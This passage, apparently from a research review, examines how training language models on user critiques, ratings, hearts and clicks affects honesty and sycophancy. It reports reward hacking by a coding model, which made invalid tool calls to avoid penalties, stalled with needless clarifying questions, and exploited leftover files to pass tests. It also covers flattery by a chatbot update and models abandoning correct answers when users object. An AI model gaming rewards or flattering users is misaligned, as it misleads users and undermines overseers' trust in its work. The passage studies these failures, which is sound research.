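Because these models' weights are fixed, the side effects can't be explained by fine-tuning making a model less careful with the truth, a possibility El and Zou's experiments could not rule out. A feedback loop alone can produce side effects. In the tweet experiment, even a one-word comparison produced them, so it is again hard to attribute them to written critiques in particular.

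Feedback given in an ordinary conversation leaves the model unchanged, so the next user's conversation starts without it. A rewritten prompt keeps its effect for as long as someone uses it, and it can also transfer to other models. Prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points without further changes. A prompt that recommends overstating one's experience could presumably transfer in the same way, although a developer could read it and delete the line.

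Training could make a critique's effect permanent. Through self-distillation, for example, a model could learn to produce an invented material or an angrier tweet without the critique. *Honesty to Subterfuge* used in-context reflection to generate highly rewarded outputs, then trained the model on them with expert iteration. But the transfer isn't automatic. When Song and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on both its first attempts and its revisions, its first attempts on most tasks ended up little or no better than after ordinary GRPO.

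The tweet experiment would be convenient for measuring this. Researchers could run one loop with verdicts alone and another with written reasons, train a copy of the model on the final tweets from each, and then have each copy write a single tweet per new headline without feedback. Any difference in toxicity or accuracy between the two copies would be an effect that lasted after the feedback ended.

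## Evidence from deployed systems and real users

Companies train deployed models on thumbs-up ratings, emoji reactions and clicks, and these binary signals have led to flattery and other side effects. Training on what users write is newer and has raised scores on standard tests, but no developer seems to have published a measurement of how critiques affect a deployed model's honesty.

### Training on what users write next

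Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on text that real users had written in reply to other models. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The main experiments used WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat in which users complained, asked for corrections or gave other feedback. Its 14,000 usable conversations contain about 50,000 model replies that users responded to, and those responses served as the critiques for self-distillation.

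| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B, earlier version | Olmo3-7B, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
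| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of these changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain there is about six more correct answers. The one large gain, for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, came with lower scores in mathematics and coding.

The users' messages seem to be the source of the gains. When the researchers simply fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. But they didn't train a model on ratings of the same replies, so we can't tell whether the messages helped more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have.

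Irrelevant messages left the scores close to zero, though a change of subject occasionally counted as mild approval of words the model had been unsure about. This may explain why training on a random sample of WildChat did little damage. Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but lost 0.6 points in mathematics and coding.

The study did not test for safety or sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong). The closest measurement is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions in which no user pushes for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% on it before training and 36.5% after.

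Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may reward misleading replies and that someone could gradually steer a personalized model toward unsafe behaviour. Their results suggest this steering could happen quickly. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of its untrained version more than 85% of the time. The judge was told to consider style and ignore factual correctness.

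Real users' comments may also help strong models less than these results suggest. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave models spontaneous user feedback and had them improve a response, without training them. A large model wrote better responses without the feedback than with it, although feedback did raise the share of improvements that concerned substance rather than style.

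### A coding model trained on hints

Composer 2.5 is the clearest example of a commercial model trained on critiques, but the critiques are hints from its developer, Cursor, not from users. In one example from *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a model tries to use a tool that does not exist, and the hint lists the available tools. Other hints concerned coding style and how the model communicates.

Cursor also reports reward hacking during this training run. In some tasks the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program, and it earned a reward if the tests passed. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Both tricks exploited the test reward, and Cursor doesn't link them to the hints. Cursor gives no rates and no comparison with a model trained without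 hints, so these examples don't show whether the hints made cheating more or less likely.

An earlier version of Composer learned from live users through numerical rewards rather than written critiques. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It converts users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

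This training also led to two kinds of reward hacking. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, who are trying to complete a task and will notice if it fails. This is plausible for code, but much less so for behaviour that users enjoy.

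### Thumbs, hearts and flattery

The best-known example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on binary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because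 users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This is a credible explanation, but OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, or any rates of sycophancy before and after the update. Its release process did not test for sycophancy at the time. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in A/B tests liked it, so OpenAI released it. The A/B tests couldn't catch the problem because they measured the same kind of approval that the training rewarded. Williams and colleagues had already produced harmful behaviour with simulated ratings of this kind.

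Meta has published more detail about a similar signal, heart reactions to chatbot replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these reactions to train a Llama model for the company's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score, which is close to rejection fine-tuning (RFT). Separate rewards covered helpfulness and safety. The table shows the results as the researchers gave hearts more weight.

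| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. Each version answered at least a million prompts, which makes the increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

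Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, which is an example of reward hacking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell, partly because users rarely send a heart when the model refuses a request, even if the refusal is justified. The study did not measure whether the replies became less truthful.

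User ratings can favour potentially harmful conversations even before anyone trains a model on those ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

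This is only a correlation. Few users rate anything, and those having intimate conversations may give more praise whatever the model says. But a reward based on these ratings would still favour such conversations.

Written feedback could have an advantage here because a later message can record regret that an earlier thumbs-up can't. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later wrote that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". However, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses only the message immediately after each reply, so it could miss such comments.

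### Clicks on real advertisements

Meta has also tested whether training for audience approval works on real audiences. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's own text. They collected about seven million pairs of past advertisements that differed only in wording, and used a binary label to mark the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then used its scores to train AdLlama with PPO.

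The reward model chose the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, which shows how hard it is to predict clicks from wording, but the training still seems to have worked. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated good advertisements. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

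This is stronger evidence that a model can learn to win over real audiences than El and Zou's test with 38 people, at least if clicks are the measure. But better writing may not explain the whole increase in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. An advertiser with more variations would probably get more clicks even if the average quality were the same.

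Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the advertisements were accurate. They report that too much training made the text repetitive or irrelevant, so they stopped before that point. An advertiser has to select each suggestion before the public sees it, a safeguard that El and Zou's simulation lacks. The advertiser knows what the phone case is made of and can reject an invented material, but may be willing to leave in a flattering exaggeration. Meta could check for such exaggerations by comparing the claims in each selected suggestion with the advertiser's original text.

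### Models that give in to objections

A user's objection to a model's answer is also a critique, and it may be wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such objections at different stages of training. The study compared 13 versions of open models from five families, starting with base models, which have learned only from general text. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

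The base models mostly kept their correct answers after an objection. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally sure. The finished models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least sure, and still abandoned 6% to 52% where they were surest. Objections that named a wrong alternative were more effective, and changed 61% to 100% of the later versions' correct answers.

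Even base models showed a different kind of sycophancy. When a question included a claim about the answer, they leaned toward that claim, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as unreliable.

Models already gave in to objections after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, so preference labels can't be the whole cause. Later training on preferences reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The models tested were fairly small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently. Only three of the base models could be tested in conversation.

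The finding matters for training on users' messages. If a model tends to drop a correct answer when someone objects, self-distillation from a mistaken objection will make the correct answer less probable, and the model could learn to give the wrong answer before anyone objects. The unchanged TruthfulQA score is mildly reassuring, but a better test would be to train on objections known to be wrong and measure the accuracy of first answers.

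### How a small bias grows

Preference training can still make sycophancy worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition for this in an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the change in how often the model agrees with it is

change = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / M

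Here p is the rate of agreement before training. A is the average of exp(strength × reward) over answers that agree with the user, C is the same average over answers that correct the user, and M is the average over all answers. Strength measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards.

Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, A is 1.5 and C is 1. Then M is 1.1, and agreement rises by 7.3 percentage points. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rise would be about half a point. Because of the exponential, strong training can increase agreement even when corrections receive higher rewards on average, if a few flattering answers receive very high rewards.

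Whether A exceeds C depends on the people who supply the preferences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

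Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias varies with who is judging and what they have been asked to judge, so it seems too simple to say that people reward flattery. The bias in written critiques should vary in the same way.

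The same study also trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on scores that a model judge gave using a written rubric. When the rubric emphasized values such as empathy or social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubric played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Context had a larger effect than the rubric. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, without any training.

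### A comparison developers could run

Observing deployed systems can show that a harm occurs in real use and that users reward it, but has not yet shown whether critiques make it more likely. OpenAI's update combined several changes, and Cursor used hints and a numerical reward in the same training run. Safety tests of a finished model have the same limitation, even if critiques were part of its training.

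A company with enough users could separate the effect of written feedback from that of satisfaction labels. It could take a set of replies with written follow-ups and have a judge label each follow-up "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". It could then train one copy of the model on the full messages and another on the labels, using the same users and replies for both. New users could be randomly assigned to the two copies, and the company could count false claims and abandoned correct answers as well as thumbs-up ratings.
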